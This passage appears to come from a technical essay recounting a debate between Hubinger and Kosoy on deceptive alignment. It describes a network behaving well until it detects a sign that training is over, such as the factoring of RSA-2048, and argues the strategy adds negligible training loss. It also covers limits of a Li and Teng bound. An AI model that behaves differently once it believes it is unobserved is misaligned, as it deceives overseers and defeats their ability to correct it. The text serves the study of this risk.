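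Hubinger objected that a network trained with this reward might not pursue it. A deceptive network could behave well until it detected a sign that training was over, such as the factoring of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody knew. The rare-prefix construction shows that this strategy could add very little to the training loss. If the sign appears in one training sequence in a billion, a network that then decides one yes-or-no question by coin toss raises its average loss by at most a billionth of a bit.

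Kosoy answered that a network trained only in artificial environments couldn't recognise the real world, provided the real world was a typical draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would need real data, which would reveal whether training was over. But he agreed that under Kosoy's definition the difficulty was realizability. Li and Teng's formula has the same limit. If a source never occurs in the training mixture, no finite C exists and the theorem gives no bound.
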